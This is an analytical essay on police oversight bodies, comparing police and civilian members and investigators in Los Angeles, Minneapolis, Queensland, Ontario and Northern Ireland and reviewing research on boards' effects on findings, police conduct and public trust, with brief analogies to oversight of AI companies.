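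In Los Angeles the department can strike lenient examiners and the defence can strike strict ones, so examiners should face pressure in both directions, but some suspect that they don't. Najuma Smith-Pollard, a pastor who joined the pool after the murder of George Floyd, had heard no cases in more than a year and thought her views on policing were the reason. Chance could also explain it. The 2021 hearings had about 119 civilian seats to fill and the pool later had 67 examiners, so purely random selection would have left roughly one in six without a case in a year like that. An internal document that the Los Angeles Times reviewed is more suggestive, since it shows that between 2015 and 2020 some examiners sat on three or four boards while one lawyer sat on 17. But it leaves out how the cases ended, so nobody can use it to check whether the busiest examiners were the most lenient.

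When Los Angeles introduced civilian panels, it also reduced the experience it required of examiners, from seven years in arbitration, mediation and administrative hearings to two years in personnel or labour relations. Because the two changes came together, the hearing data can't separate their effects. Even so, most of the examiners whose names the commission released in 2023 were lawyers or professional arbitrators. About a third were former law enforcement officers or had worked closely with the department, so even an all-civilian panel might include a retired officer.

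Many civilians were unfamiliar with police rules. Mark Furniss, who helped present the inspector general's November 2022 review, complained that some examiners "don't believe in the term 'unbecoming conduct'" and would not convict without a specific written policy. Joseph Rouzan, an examiner who had served in the department, told the Los Angeles Times that a civilian may treat a lie as a minor offence without realising that an officer with a credibility problem cannot write reports or testify and ends up behind a desk. He suspected that defence lawyers avoided people like him because of this knowledge. In Los Angeles, such expertise would have made the penalties heavier, whereas defenders of police seats in New York and St. Paul say it protects officers from unfair findings.

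Better advocacy might have given civilians some of that knowledge. At the time of the 2022 review, "department advocates" without formal legal training presented the department's case, often against lawyers who specialised in these hearings. The department had this disadvantage before both types of panel, but it may have mattered more with civilians, who depended on the advocate to explain the rules. The city later began replacing the advocates with its own attorneys. According to the summaries in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Archived OIG Reports*, the attorneys had led five cases by May 2024 and succeeded in four.

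According to LAPD's *2024 Summary of Complaints*, panels upheld 15 of 30 firings, reduced 13 and acquitted two officers. The summary does not list the type of panel. If officers still chose civilian panels as consistently as they had in 2022, then civilian panels upheld half of all firings, the same share as the mixed panels of 2019–2021. That would suggest that poor advocacy, or the chief's choice of cases, partly caused the earlier gap. The chief did much worse in the 17 appeals against lesser penalties. Panels reduced seven, increased one, and threw out nine because the officer was not guilty or the deadline had passed.

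Differences in the strength of the cases are the hardest explanation to rule out. The inspector general's office did not adjust for the quality of the evidence, and the older complaints that went to mixed panels may have been stronger or weaker than the newer ones. A fair test would give senior officers and civilians the same transcripts without telling either group what the chief had recommended.

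### Whose side a senior officer is on

The union's explanation is that the mixed panels were too harsh. Captains and commanders judge charges brought by their own boss, and the union's spokesman, Tom Saggau, said they felt unspoken pressure to go along with past chiefs. He argued that an officer who crosses a superior is unlikely to be promoted. He also asked whether the chief should have imposed discipline at all in the many cases that panels overturned.

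Both points have merit. The outcome figures measure agreement with the chief, and the chief can be wrong. But mixed panels did not rubber-stamp the charges, and any pressure from above often failed. Between 2016 and June 2019, they declined to uphold 43 of 97 firings, and in 15 of those cases they cleared the officer completely.

Police managers and the officers they supervise want different things from a disciplinary system. A chief answers for lawsuits and scandals and has to find work for officers who can no longer testify. The rank and file want protection from arbitrary punishment, and they pay a union to secure it. In Los Angeles, police management brings the charge, so a senior officer who upholds it is siding with the department. In New York, civilian investigators bring the charge, so a police designee who rejects it may also be siding with the department. Loyalty to the department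 could therefore make panels strict in Los Angeles and lenient in New York.

This limits what we can learn from Los Angeles about police members in general. The cases there show how senior officers treat subordinates whom their chief already wants to fire, but they are little guide to how those officers would judge the chief or a practice that the whole department follows. Managers and employees at an AI company also have different interests, and an engineer on an evaluation panel might be strict about a colleague's carelessness while defending the company's decision to release a model.

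The inspector general's office largely sides with the chief. In the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Board of Rights Reforms Report on Moving Clause 5* (2024), it repeats its 2022 view that the board can force a chief to keep an officer the chief considers unfit, leaving the chief no recourse. It wants the chief to have a more direct role, and it asks for a follow-up review if the city changes the mix of officers and civilians. That review would be useful because the first change came at the same time as a new choice and new qualifications.

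### Attempts to change the system

In early 2023, Mayor Karen Bass and the police chief, Michel Moore, wanted to repeal the all-civilian option. In 2024 the council backed a ballot measure that would have let the chief fire officers outright for some serious misconduct, but Bass vetoed it.

A commission on reforming the city charter revived the idea in 2026. In June the council sent to committee, for more study, a proposal to let the police chief fire officers, who could then appeal. The police union had objected that the city failed to bargain with it over changes to discipline (MyNewsLA, *Police Union Alleges Foul Play Over LA City Charter Reform Proposal Process*, 2026). City officials replied that they had invited the union several times to bargain. Only a handful of mostly minor amendments reached the November ballot, according to Greene's *Los Angeles charter reform died in June* (2026).

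As of December 2026, accused officers in Los Angeles still choose who will judge them. A new council committee first met on September 30, and its chair, Tim McOsker, named police discipline among his interests. He hopes to have final proposals ready by the summer of 2027, but voters would not see them until 2028, according to MyNewsLA's *Committee to Explore Council Expansion, LAPD Accountability Measures* (2026).

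### Minneapolis and the even panel

In 2012, Minneapolis replaced its civilian review authority with an Office of Police Conduct Review, which the police department and the city's civil rights department ran jointly. Panels of two civilians and two sworn officers read completed investigations and advised the police chief on whether a complaint had merit, and the chief decided on discipline. The city later cut the number of officers on each panel from two to one.

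A panel of two officers and two civilians can deadlock, and the effect depends on how the rules treat a tie. If a finding of misconduct needs a majority, the two officers can block it by voting together, and the two civilians can block an exoneration in the same way. But if a tie counts as no finding, every tie benefits the accused officer.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that each civilian votes to find misconduct with probability $q$ and each officer with probability $r$, all independently. A panel of four then ties with probability

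$$T = q^2(1-r)^2 + (1-q)^2r^2 + 4q(1-q)r(1-r).$$

With $q = 0.7$ and $r = 0.4$, the panel ties 39% of the time and reaches a majority for misconduct 38% of the time. Removing one officer raises the chance of a majority for misconduct to 66%, even though the remaining members are no stricter. The two civilians can now decide the case without the officer if they agree. As in the New York illustration, real votes would not be independent, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

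It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Minneapolis. No published data appear to separate the officers' votes from the civilians', count the ties, or compare outcomes before and after the city removed one officer. A low rate of discipline there would not prove that it happened, because the chief made the final decision and many complaints never reached a panel.

The US Justice Department's June 2023 findings on the Minneapolis police point to problems in the stages before a complaint reaches a panel. Investigators found that staff closed complaints that deserved a proper investigation and diverted serious allegations to coaching, an informal correction that does not count as discipline. A panel cannot influence complaints it never receives, whatever its mix of officers and civilians.

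## Police officers and former officers as investigators

In Minneapolis, staff closed or diverted some complaints before any panel saw them. Investigators everywhere have some of this influence because they choose which witnesses to interview, what to ask the accused officer and when to stop looking. A board or prosecutor then works from what they found. Many oversight bodies use retired officers or police officers on loan as investigators, so a body may still rely on police judgment for most of its facts even if the police have no votes on it.

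### Queensland's investigators on loan

The Australian state of Queensland created its Criminal Justice Commission after the Fitzgerald inquiry into police corruption reported in 1989. The inquiry recommended closing an earlier complaints tribunal, which, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology, had faced repeated criticism for its lack of commitment to detecting corruption. The new commission had a broader role, but many of its investigators were on loan from the police and could expect to return to the force.

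In 2000, Prenzler tested capture theory by analysing reports on significant issues involving both the commission and the police, to see how firmly the commission had dealt with the police. The commission had enforced the rules zealously in some cases, but in general it was weak at both enforcement and giving the police direction. The evidence did not confirm direct capture, but audits of investigations indicated that police involvement in investigations and discipline had contributed to many complaints falling away between allegation and punishment.

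Many valid complaints can be lost even if nobody deliberately suppresses one. As an invented example, suppose a valid complaint has to survive four decisions: to accept it, investigate it fully, find misconduct and impose discipline. If 90% of valid complaints survive each decision, about 66% ($0.9^4$) reach the end. If 80% survive each one, only 41% do. The difference at any single stage might be too small to notice. Officers on loan may influence several of these stages, whereas a board member votes at only one.

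Prenzler thought the commission's structure had exposed it to capture. Besides using police investigators, it ran joint operations with the police against organised crime and helped police management. Each arrangement could encourage restraint in investigating the police. An officer on loan may soon be working beside the people under investigation. A commission that needs police help with raids could lose that help by antagonising the force, and if it advises police managers, it may later have to judge the results of its own advice.

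He also suggested other causes that don't require police pressure, which were a strategy of appeasement, an overly legalistic culture and poor quality control. The commission had all these features at once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the attrition came from secondment. Prenzler's remedies addressed several of them. He proposed separating the commission more clearly from the police, assessing the quality of its work, and ending its role in helping police management. He went further in *Queensland's New Crime and Corruption Commission*, arguing that a model commission would train its own civilian investigators and handle every complaint directly, though it could leave minor ones to others as a compromise.

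### What a former officer knows

A body that stops using police investigators has to find their skills elsewhere. In the *Report of the Independent Police Oversight Review* (2017), appeal court judge Michael Tulloch makes a detailed case for keeping some former officers. He wrote the report for the government of Ontario, where the Special Investigations Unit (SIU) investigates deaths and serious injuries involving the police and can bring criminal charges.

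After a fatal police shooting, whoever arrives first has to secure the scene before anyone disturbs it, and a retired detective has probably done that many times. Investigators then conduct interviews, where a badly worded question can make an answer useless in court. Former officers also know police policies and procedures, so they may notice that a report or radio log is missing from the file. Because they understand informal practices too, they may recognise a stock explanation that fits the rules better than the facts. Tulloch adds that police witnesses may speak more openly to someone who has done their job.

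A police shooting is in some ways simpler to investigate than an ordinary murder, because investigators usually know from the start who fired. The main question is whether the force was reasonable, necessary and proportionate, so investigators need less skill at identifying suspects and more understanding of how officers use force. An investigator who has faced a suspect with a knife may recognize a false claim of fear, but may also accept a weak one because the fear is familiar.

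There is little evidence on whether civilians do the job worse. The National Audit Office (2008), Britain's public spending watchdog, published research on the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC) for England and Wales in which sixteen officers called the commission's investigators inexperienced and said they lacked the evidence-gathering and interviewing skills for complex cases. Those officers had been through the complaints process themselves and may have resented it. Four of the six complainants in the same research thought their investigation had not been impartial. These numbers are tiny, but the commission apparently seemed amateurish to officers and still failed to convince complainants that it was independent.

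British Columbia's Independent Investigations Office is a better test, because it aims eventually to employ only investigators who have never been police officers. The office's *Report of the s. 42 Review of the Independent Investigations Office* (2019) recommended further interview training for all investigators, both former officers and civilians, which suggests a gap in skills but doesn't show which group was weaker. The review also recommended a police college course for team directors, so even an office that hires only civilians can still learn its methods from the police.

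### Skill and bias in the same person

The criminologist Stephen Savage interviewed more than 100 people at three oversight bodies in Britain and Ireland, and asked how investigators with and without police backgrounds got on. His *Seeking 'Civilianness'* (2013) concludes that bodies under civilian control are civilian to varying degrees, and that some police culture persists inside them. His companion article, *Thinking Independence*, describes investigators who aspired to independence but faced a constant risk of regulatory capture.

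*Police Complaints Procedures in the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Walsh, 2016) cites Savage's finding that between a quarter and a third of the investigators came from the force under investigation or another force. Walsh accepts that former officers brought skills that new complaints bodies could not easily find elsewhere. But he also thinks they tend to see events from the accused officer's point of view, and that the appearance of bias alone is enough to make them counterproductive.

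Other practitioners were less categorical. Prenzler, in *Managing Police Conduct*, summarises interviews in which people at oversight bodies discussed four kinds of investigator:

- insiders, who mostly served in the force under scrutiny;
- "insider outsiders", who served in a different force;
- "outsider insiders", who come from allied regulatory agencies;
- outsiders, whom the oversight body trains itself.

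Someone who leaves an AI company for a government safety institute would belong to the first or second group, depending on whose model they test. The interviewees considered outsiders ideal but saw significant benefits in carefully chosen people from other forces and from regulators. Prenzler expects investigations to become more impartial as the share of outsiders grows. That is plausible, but interviews show only what colleagues think of one another's work, so they can't establish whether a team with more outsiders would have reached a different finding on the same evidence.

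### Ontario: a quota for each team

Ontario set up the Special Investigations Unit in 1990, after police shot and killed two Black men in the Toronto area. Its investigators may not be serving officers. Former officers may investigate any force except one they used to work for.

In 2008 the provincial ombudsman, André Marin, published a highly critical report on the unit, *Oversight Unseen*. CTV News' *SIU ineffective police watchdog* reports his complaint that investigators, many of them former officers, were loyal to a "police culture" that the unit needed to root out. But the Stouffville Sun-Tribune (2008) quotes him as saying that the prominence of former police "does not automatically mean" that investigations are improperly biased. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Government failing to support police watchdog*, he found that the unit had too few resources, its investigations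 lacked rigour, and people perceived it as favouring the police. He recommended hiring more investigators from outside policing.

A later report by the ombudsman identified problems that recruitment could not fix. Ministry officials had discouraged the unit's director from speaking out when police failed to cooperate, and had dismissed concerns about lawyers vetting the notes of officers involved in a case. Such vetting leaves investigators with less information, however independent they are.

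When Tulloch reviewed the unit, a former director told him that the bias was real, because some former officers identified too closely with the police. Tulloch still rejected a ban on former officers. He reasoned that a civilian can be strongly pro-police and a former officer can be scrupulously fair, so the unit should assess each candidate's attitudes. But he recommended that at least half of the non-forensic investigators on each team have no background in policing. He left out forensic staff because he had heard that they would be almost impossible to find outside policing.

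Tulloch wanted a stricter limit at the separate office that handles public complaints about police conduct, with former officers making up no more than 25% of its investigators. That office does not conduct criminal investigations, so a detective's experience is less useful there, and people complaining about the police may find former officers intimidating.

The unit has since published new staffing figures in Special Investigations Unit's *SIU Representative Workforce, May 2025* (2025).

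| SIU investigators with a police background | 2017 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 3 of 15 (20%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| On call | 31 of 41 (76%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| All non-forensic, without managers | 34 of 56 (61%) | 26 of 41 (63%) |
| Forensic, without managers | 9 of 9 (100%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

The overall non-forensic share barely changed in eight years, but the share among full-time investigators nearly tripled. The full-time share could be even higher, because the unit says only that the other seven have no policing experience "in Ontario", and they may have served elsewhere.

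Tulloch's quota applies to the team on each case, so staff totals can't show whether the unit meets it. But with 26 former officers and 15 civilians, it would be hard to meet. For every team to be at least half civilian, the civilians would have to take on an average of over 70% more assignments each than the former officers.

The quota also doesn't determine who reaches the scene first. For incidents outside the Toronto area, the unit has relied on on-call investigators who live nearby to secure the scene and interview witnesses quickly. The work has been irregular and poorly paid, which suits retired officers with pensions better than people who need a steady salary. Tulloch therefore recommended higher pay along with the quota, and suggested recruiting from child welfare, insurance and other regulators.

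Hiring from the police also affects what investigators know besides policing. Knowledge of a community can matter as much as knowledge of the police when witnesses are deciding whether to talk. In December 2024 the Nishnawbe Aski Police Service became the first Indigenous force under the unit's oversight (Special Investigations Unit, 2025). The unit appointed a senior adviser on Indigenous relations to prepare for the change. In May 2025, three of its 94 employees were Indigenous, and none of the three was an investigator.

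In 2024–25 the unit opened 361 investigations, and Lanark Leeds Today reports that it charged 18 officers. Those numbers, like St. Paul's rate of sustained findings, can't show whether anyone was lenient.

### Northern Ireland: independent, with former officers on staff

The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland opened in 2000 and investigates almost every complaint itself. Its investigators can arrest people and search premises. The law bars former police officers from serving as Ombudsman. In a submission to Queensland's parliament, Prenzler called the office "the most successful police oversight agency in the world".

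It has earned this reputation while employing many former officers. *Reconciling stakeholder interests in police complaints and discipline systems* (Prenzler, Mihinjac and Porter, 2013) cites a 2011 official inspection that found former officers made up around 41% of its investigative staff. That is above the range Savage found across his three bodies, possibly because the inspectors counted staff differently. The paper still classed Northern Ireland's system as the only independent one in its review. It placed Queensland's among the police-dominated systems because the police handled most complaints there and officers on loan carried out the commission's own investigations.

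The review gathered surveys of people who had complained about the police. In the police-dominated systems, large majorities were dissatisfied in 24 of 26 surveys. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, an average of 59% of complainants were satisfied overall over ten years, and 72% thought the Ombudsman's staff were impartial over eight years. Only 41% liked the outcome of their case, which suggests that many trusted the office even though it had disappointed them. The review also found high satisfaction among officers whose cases an independent body had handled, which weakens the claim that officers will accept only investigators with police experience.

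Israel also had an outside agency, but it employed former officers of the force under investigation, and most complainants there were dissatisfied. The review covered only one independent system, Northern Ireland's, so it can't separate the effects of that system's design from those of its circumstances. The office was new and came with a wider effort to win the trust of a community deeply alienated from the police. The review therefore doesn't establish that former officers do little harm when someone independent directs them and the police don't get the case first.

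In 2011 the office's chief executive resigned, complaining that its operational independence from the police was shrinking. An inspection then found that staff and outside groups lacked confidence in how the office had investigated several major cases. The inspectors had doubts about some "legacy" cases, which date from Northern Ireland's decades of conflict, but were confident in the office's independence on current ones. The Ombudsman retired early. Former officers on the staff may have contributed to the problem, but the inspectors thought the necessary safeguards were mostly in place.

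The office has recently changed leaders again. Marie Anderson retired as Ombudsman on December 31, 2025, according to the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland's *Police Ombudsman's retirement* (2026). Jacqui Durkin, whose background is in the civil service, took over nearly six months later, on June 26. During the gap, the chief executive, Hugh Hume, a former senior officer in the Police Service of Northern Ireland, told partners that interim arrangements were in place. The Irish News' *New Police Ombudsman chief executive once exonerated in high profile investigation* reports that the office he now manages investigated him and other senior officers and cleared them in 2018.

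Nothing in that history shows that Hume is biased, but it does show that the law bars former officers only from the top post, not from the one below it. Tulloch anticipated this problem in Ontario and recommended that the unit's new deputy director, who would share the power to bring charges, also be someone who had never served in the police. The SDLP (2026), a Northern Irish party, argued that policing experience in the leadership makes it even more important for the office to demonstrate complete independence.

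Some critics fear the opposite bias, against officers. In August 2026 Jon Burrows, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party and a former head of the police service's discipline branch, asked Durkin to confirm that her investigators would not presume accused officers guilty. 4ni's *Burrows Presses Police Ombudsman For Impartiality Assurances* (2026) reports that he was responding to her remarks in an interview about sexual abuse by officers. In September the office told the region's policing board that it had found three issues of concern in the 148 assault allegations from 2025–26 it had investigated so far, a rate of 2% that can't show whether the office is too harsh or too lenient.

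### Limiting bias without losing the skills

Training is the obvious way to reduce a body's dependence on former officers. In 2017, half the investigators at Québec's investigations bureau had a police background. The bureau developed a 400-hour course with three universities and required all its investigators to take it. Northern Ireland's investigators complete programmes that a local university accredits. In Ontario, Tulloch found that the SIU trained its investigators at the provincial police college, where they sometimes had to wait for spare places and risked absorbing a police outlook. He wanted a separate course and a formal qualification, which would also help civilian investigators when defence lawyers questioned their competence in court.

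A ban on investigating one's former force addresses a narrower problem, which is that former officers could end up investigating old colleagues. The Home Affairs Committee's *Independent Police Complaints Commission fails to inspire trust say MPs* (2010) reports that British MPs had this worry about the IPCC. Ontario's ban should prevent it, and British Columbia excludes anyone who served as an officer in the province within the previous five years. But neither rule addresses an outlook that officers in different forces share. A ban like Ontario's is also harder to use in a place like Northern Ireland, where nearly every local recruit with police experience would come from the main force.

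Mixed teams let each kind of investigator do what they do best. Tulloch suggests that civilian witnesses may respond better to an investigator who was never an officer, and police witnesses to one who was. Colleagues can also challenge each other's assumptions, provided that the former officers don't always lead. In 2013, Professional Security reported, MPs suggested that no more than 20% of the IPCC's investigators come straight from a police career, a much lower share than Tulloch proposed for Ontario. By 2017 about 25% of its investigators were former officers. But the MPs had noted in 2010 that the police themselves investigated 99 of every 100 complaints in England and Wales, so changing the commission's staff could affect only the few cases it took on.

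A body that sends back its police investigators also needs a way to handle sudden increases in work. McCambridge reports in *Multiple potential victims of ex-PSNI officer identified in sex offences probe* that Hume warned of possible effects on other investigations in Northern Ireland because one case against a former officer was taking "all available resources". Borrowing police detectives would be quick, but it would bring back the problem Prenzler described in Queensland. A reserve of trained investigators from other regulators would be safer, though it would need funding between emergencies.

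Outside audits are the most direct check on the work. Prenzler's evidence of attrition came from audits, and examining the complaints about Northern Ireland's legacy cases required an outside inspection. A useful next step would be to give reviewers a random sample of closed files with the investigators' names and backgrounds removed. The reviewers could record which witnesses the investigators didn't interview, which explanations they didn't test, and whether the evidence supported the finding. If former officers' files had fewer gaps but more lenient conclusions, an oversight body could keep the former officers on scene work and interviews and have someone else decide what the evidence proves.

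## What studies across cities show about findings, conduct and public trust

New York's vote records and Los Angeles's hearings each come from one city, where local politics or a few strong personalities could explain the results. Comparing many cities reduces that problem, but national data usually record whether a city has a board, sometimes its powers, and rarely who sits on it. Most of the research therefore shows the effects of boards in general and is only indirect evidence on whether police should be members.

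### Two opposite results on findings

*Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman, 2006) used a Justice Department survey of 798 US law enforcement agencies with at least 100 officers each, which together received 26,556 complaints about force in 2002. Municipal police departments in places with a civilian board sustained 6% of these complaints, compared with 11% for those without one.

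Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, seemed to find the opposite. They collected 5,563 allegations, covering two years of complaints from each of eight cities between 2004 and 2008, and grouped the cities by how they handled complaints. The last column of the table compares the odds of a sustained finding with those in the first row, after adjusting for the type of allegation.

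| Who handled complaints | Cities | Allegations | Sustained | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs only | Fort Wayne, Columbus | 1,967 | 11.8% | 1 |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 813 | 10.0% | 0.85 (not significant) |
| The same, plus citizen review of the outcome | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte | 769 | 18.6% | 1.78 |
| The same, plus an independent intake office | Portland | 1,285 | 2.2% | 0.20 |
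| Internal affairs and independent investigators | Albuquerque | 729 | 16.5% | 1.22 (not significant) |

The 78% increase in odds comes from three cities where the police did all the investigating and citizens only reviewed final decisions or appeals, although *Civilian Oversight*, a research review by the Council on Criminal Justice, credits it to "some form of independent civilian review". The two cities with independent offices showed no such increase. The odds were 80% lower in Portland, where the office took in complaints and decided which to refer for investigation, and not significantly different in Albuquerque, where the office investigated serious allegations itself.

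A 78% increase in the odds is also smaller than it sounds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a sustained rate of 11.8% means odds of about 0.134. Multiplying those odds by 1.78 gives 0.239, or a rate of about 19%.

St. Petersburg, which sustained 29% of its allegations, accounts for much of that increase. The other two cities with citizen review together sustained 13.5%, not far above the cities that used only internal affairs. However, a larger share of their allegations involved force, and the eight cities almost never sustained those (21 of 1,108). Both cities also had higher odds of sustaining an allegation than Columbus after adjustment. But the analysis treats thousands of allegations as separate observations when the type of oversight varied among only eight cities, so the effect of a strict chief in St. Petersburg would be indistinguishable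 from an effect of citizen review.

Both results could be accurate, partly because they measure different things. Hickman counted only complaints about force, while four-fifths of Terrill and Ingram's allegations were about something else. Hickman's departments with boards were also far larger than those without. They received an average of 158 force complaints each, or 11.9 per 100 officers, which implies about 1,300 officers per department, compared with about 270 by the same calculation for departments without a board. Agencies with 1,000 or more officers sustained 6% of complaints, roughly half the rate of smaller ones, so the gap Hickman found may mostly reflect size.

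The number of complaints matters too. Departments without a board received only 6.6 complaints per 100 officers. Multiplying each complaint rate by its sustained rate gives

$$11.9 \times 0.06 \approx 0.71 \quad\text{and}\quad 6.6 \times 0.11 \approx 0.73$$

sustained complaints per 100 officers, which is practically the same. Departments with boards had just as many proven cases per officer and many more unproven ones. In places with boards, 42% of complaints ended without enough evidence either way, compared with 25% elsewhere. A board might cause this by making it easier to complain, although a city with worse policing might also be more likely to set up a board.

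It would be unwise to rely heavily on any of these survey figures. Hickman later checked the data with Poore in *National Data on Citizen Complaints About Police Use of Force* (2015). According to the USA Today Network, they concluded that the data had "serious, if not fatal, measurement flaws" and that nobody should use them for comparisons. Some agencies had reported complaints of every kind, and others had included officers' own reports of using force. Terrill and Ingram applied one coding scheme to every city's records, so their evidence is better, though thin.

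Their study also compared types of investigator within the same city, which bears more directly on who should judge. Allegations that the accused officer's own commanders investigated had 39% lower odds of being sustained than those that internal affairs investigated. Independent investigators did not differ significantly from internal affairs. Commanders tended to get the minor cases, and adjusting for the type of allegation only partly corrects for that. Still, the result suggests that an investigator's closeness to the accused may matter more than whether the investigator is a police officer.

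### Police conduct after a city creates a board

A board might change how officers behave even if it sustains few complaints, because officers know that someone may review their actions. Krishnamurthy (2023), in *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing*, tested this using data from 242 US cities of more than 100,000 people. The arrest records cover 1980 to 2020, and the data on police killings start in 2000.

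Simply comparing cities with and without boards would mislead, because cities with boards are larger and more diverse and have bigger police budgets. Comparing one city before and after it creates a board would also mislead, because arrests may be falling everywhere. Krishnamurthy used a method called matched difference-in-differences, which combines the two comparisons. It pairs each city that created a board with up to 20 cities that had the same history of having or lacking a board over the previous five years. It then gives more weight to those that most resemble the first city in population, demographics, police budget and number of officers. The estimated effect is

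$$\text{effect} = (\text{change in the board city}) - (\text{average change in its matches}).$$

Suppose that low-level arrests fall from 1,000 to 900 in a city with a new board and from 1,000 to 930 in the matched cities. Arrests in the first city would probably have fallen by 70 anyway, so the method attributes only the other 30 to the board. This assumes that, without the board, the city would have followed the same trend as the matched cities.

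That assumption may not hold, because cities usually create boards after a crisis. The Council on Criminal Justice cites a survey of 97 oversight agencies in which nearly eight in ten had grown out of a local crisis over excessive force or racial bias. A city is likely to have a better year after an unusually bad one, which would tend to make a new board look effective.

Krishnamurthy nonetheless found no detectable drop in police killings in the five years after a city created a board. The estimates were slightly positive in four of those years. Arrests for low-level offences, such as disorderly conduct and drug possession, fell by around 9% of the average rate, or about 160 arrests per city each year. Chance could explain the drop, however. Low-level arrests of Black residents fell by nearly 120 per 100,000 in the first year and then returned to their earlier level. The share of homicides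 that police solved didn't change detectably either.

These results provide no evidence that setting up a typical board noticeably reduces police violence within five years. Boards may still have an effect, however. The study cannot rule out a lasting 9% drop in low-level arrests, which would matter to many people, and it leaves out some large departments with patchy crime data, including Chicago's and Minneapolis's.

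*The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance* (Kim, 2022) matched police agencies that had civilian oversight with similar agencies that did not. It found no significant difference in arrests, crime reduction, deadly force or killings of officers, but the share of crimes solved was significantly lower with oversight, by 2.71 percentage points. That could mean that oversight makes officers less active, but it could also be due to chance. Across five independent measures, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

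Two other studies were more favourable to boards. Ali and Pirog (2019) examined racial disparities in 80 jurisdictions with boards. By the Council's account, boards were associated with smaller disparities in disorderly conduct arrests and in killings by police, and the size of the reduction depended on how much authority the board had to investigate. The Council reports that *Examining the Accountability-Performance Link* (Ali and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020), which covered 217 cities, linked boards with broad authority to less violent crime and fewer killings of officers, and boards with narrow authority to more violent crime. Neither study accounted for other changes over the period, such as police reforms adopted alongside a board, so Krishnamurthy's before-and-after design deserves more weight.

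Tighter oversight can change what police officers do, although not always in the way reformers want. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied the Los Angeles police after a corruption scandal in the department's Rampart division. Formal oversight increased sharply in 1998 and eased in late 2002. Between those changes, arrests fell by 40% relative to crime, and then they recovered. The county sheriff's department, which did not have the same reforms, showed no such pattern, even at stations surrounded by city police territory. Officers called their response "drive and wave". They may have been making fewer bad arrests or just avoiding work that could lead to a complaint.

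### Whether boards need the power to punish

Krishnamurthy blames the weak results on weak boards. Only 10.5% of the boards studied could discipline officers, and city politicians chose or approved the members of nearly 95%. Officers have little to fear from a board that can only write to the chief, and board members have little reason to upset the mayor who appointed them. The Council also concludes that boards with more authority are more likely to get results, but warns that the research behind this is flawed.

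The explanation is plausible but can't be tested with Krishnamurthy's data. The three exceptions to political selection, in Detroit, Newark and Atlanta, made up about 5% of the boards the study classified. Only about six boards must therefore have had disciplinary power, and none of these also had members chosen by the public or community groups. A board can also be weaker in practice than its legal powers suggest. A former supervisor at Chicago's oversight board told Krishnamurthy that the board could fire or suspend officers but never did.

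Terrill and Ingram's results don't fit neatly with this explanation. The three cities in their study with citizen review boards upheld more complaints than the rest, even though the boards did no investigating. Internal affairs officers may work more carefully if they expect outsiders to read the file. If so, review has some effect, at least on the quality of findings, even without any power to punish. Alternatively, the three cities may simply have had stricter departments.

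Better evidence on individual decision-makers comes from Chicago, where complaints were assigned to supervising investigators almost at random. Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, found that officers drew fewer new complaints over the next three months when the complaints against them went to supervisors who were more inclined than others to obtain the sworn statements an investigation required. Because assignment was nearly random, differences between the officers are unlikely to explain the result. Who handles a complaint can evidently affect an officer's conduct, even when the institution and its formal powers stay the same.

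### Trust in the board and trust in the chief

Many people support civilian boards more for the trust they might create than for their findings. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, tested whether boards increase trust in a survey experiment with 2,503 American adults. Everyone read about a fictional Officer Jones, who had sworn at someone, used a taser or fired a gun while serving a warrant. In some versions, only the police chief announced a conclusion. In others, a civilian board had also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief. Respondents then used a five-point scale to rate their trust in the investigation, the chief and, where there was one, the board.

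Mentioning a board raised trust in the fairness of the investigation by 0.03 points on average, and the margin of error makes a true average gain of much more than 0.1 points unlikely. But people who strongly disliked the police trusted the process more when a board took part, and they are often the people reformers most want to reassure.

Disagreement had much larger effects. Trust in the chief fell by 0.35 points when the board found misconduct that the chief had denied, and by 0.41 when it cleared an officer whom the chief had found at fault. When the board agreed with a chief who had cleared the officer, trust in the chief rose by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. If that gain were real, a board could contradict such a chief in about a quarter of cases without lowering average trust in the chief.

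Schiff and colleagues conclude that boards are a net liability if the main aim is to strengthen police legitimacy. That aim is questionable, because people should trust a chief less when a board shows that the chief wrongly cleared an officer. A board that always agreed with the chief would avoid this loss of trust, but it would be worthless. Likewise, an AI evaluation institute that never contradicted a developer would protect the developer's reputation but give the public no useful information.

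The board lost trust too. When it alone found misconduct, its rating was 0.15 points lower than when both it and the chief cleared the officer. When it alone cleared the officer, its rating was 0.38 points lower than when both found misconduct. Schiff and colleagues had predicted this larger loss, reasoning that people would see a lenient board as captured. The Los Angeles panels that rejected the chief's firings were similarly more lenient than the chief. If police members made a board more lenient than the chief, they could damage public trust in it without doing anything improper.

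These averages combine sharply different responses from Democrats and Republicans. When the board found misconduct and the chief did not, 69% of Democrats sided with the board and 61% of Republicans with the chief. When the chief found misconduct and the board did not, 70% of Democrats sided with the chief and 66% of Republicans with the board. Most people apparently cared more about the verdict than about which institution had reached it.

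Interviews with people who have filed complaints support a similar conclusion, because complainants judged the process mainly by its outcome. Northern Ireland is a partial exception, because many complainants there trusted the Ombudsman's staff even though they disliked the result.

The design of a police oversight board may matter more than its existence. Krishnamurthy showed each of 1,537 Chicago residents one of four proposals, in which board members were either elected or appointed and could either discipline officers or only advise. The city had considered versions of all four. Residents were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would report misconduct or attend meetings if the board had disciplinary power and elected members. The effect was strongest in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

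A second experiment, with 2,190 people nationwide, gave a similar result for trust. It used a conjoint design, which randomly varies the features of invented boards so that researchers can separate the effect of each feature. People trusted boards more when the boards had stronger disciplinary powers and the public had more control over who served.

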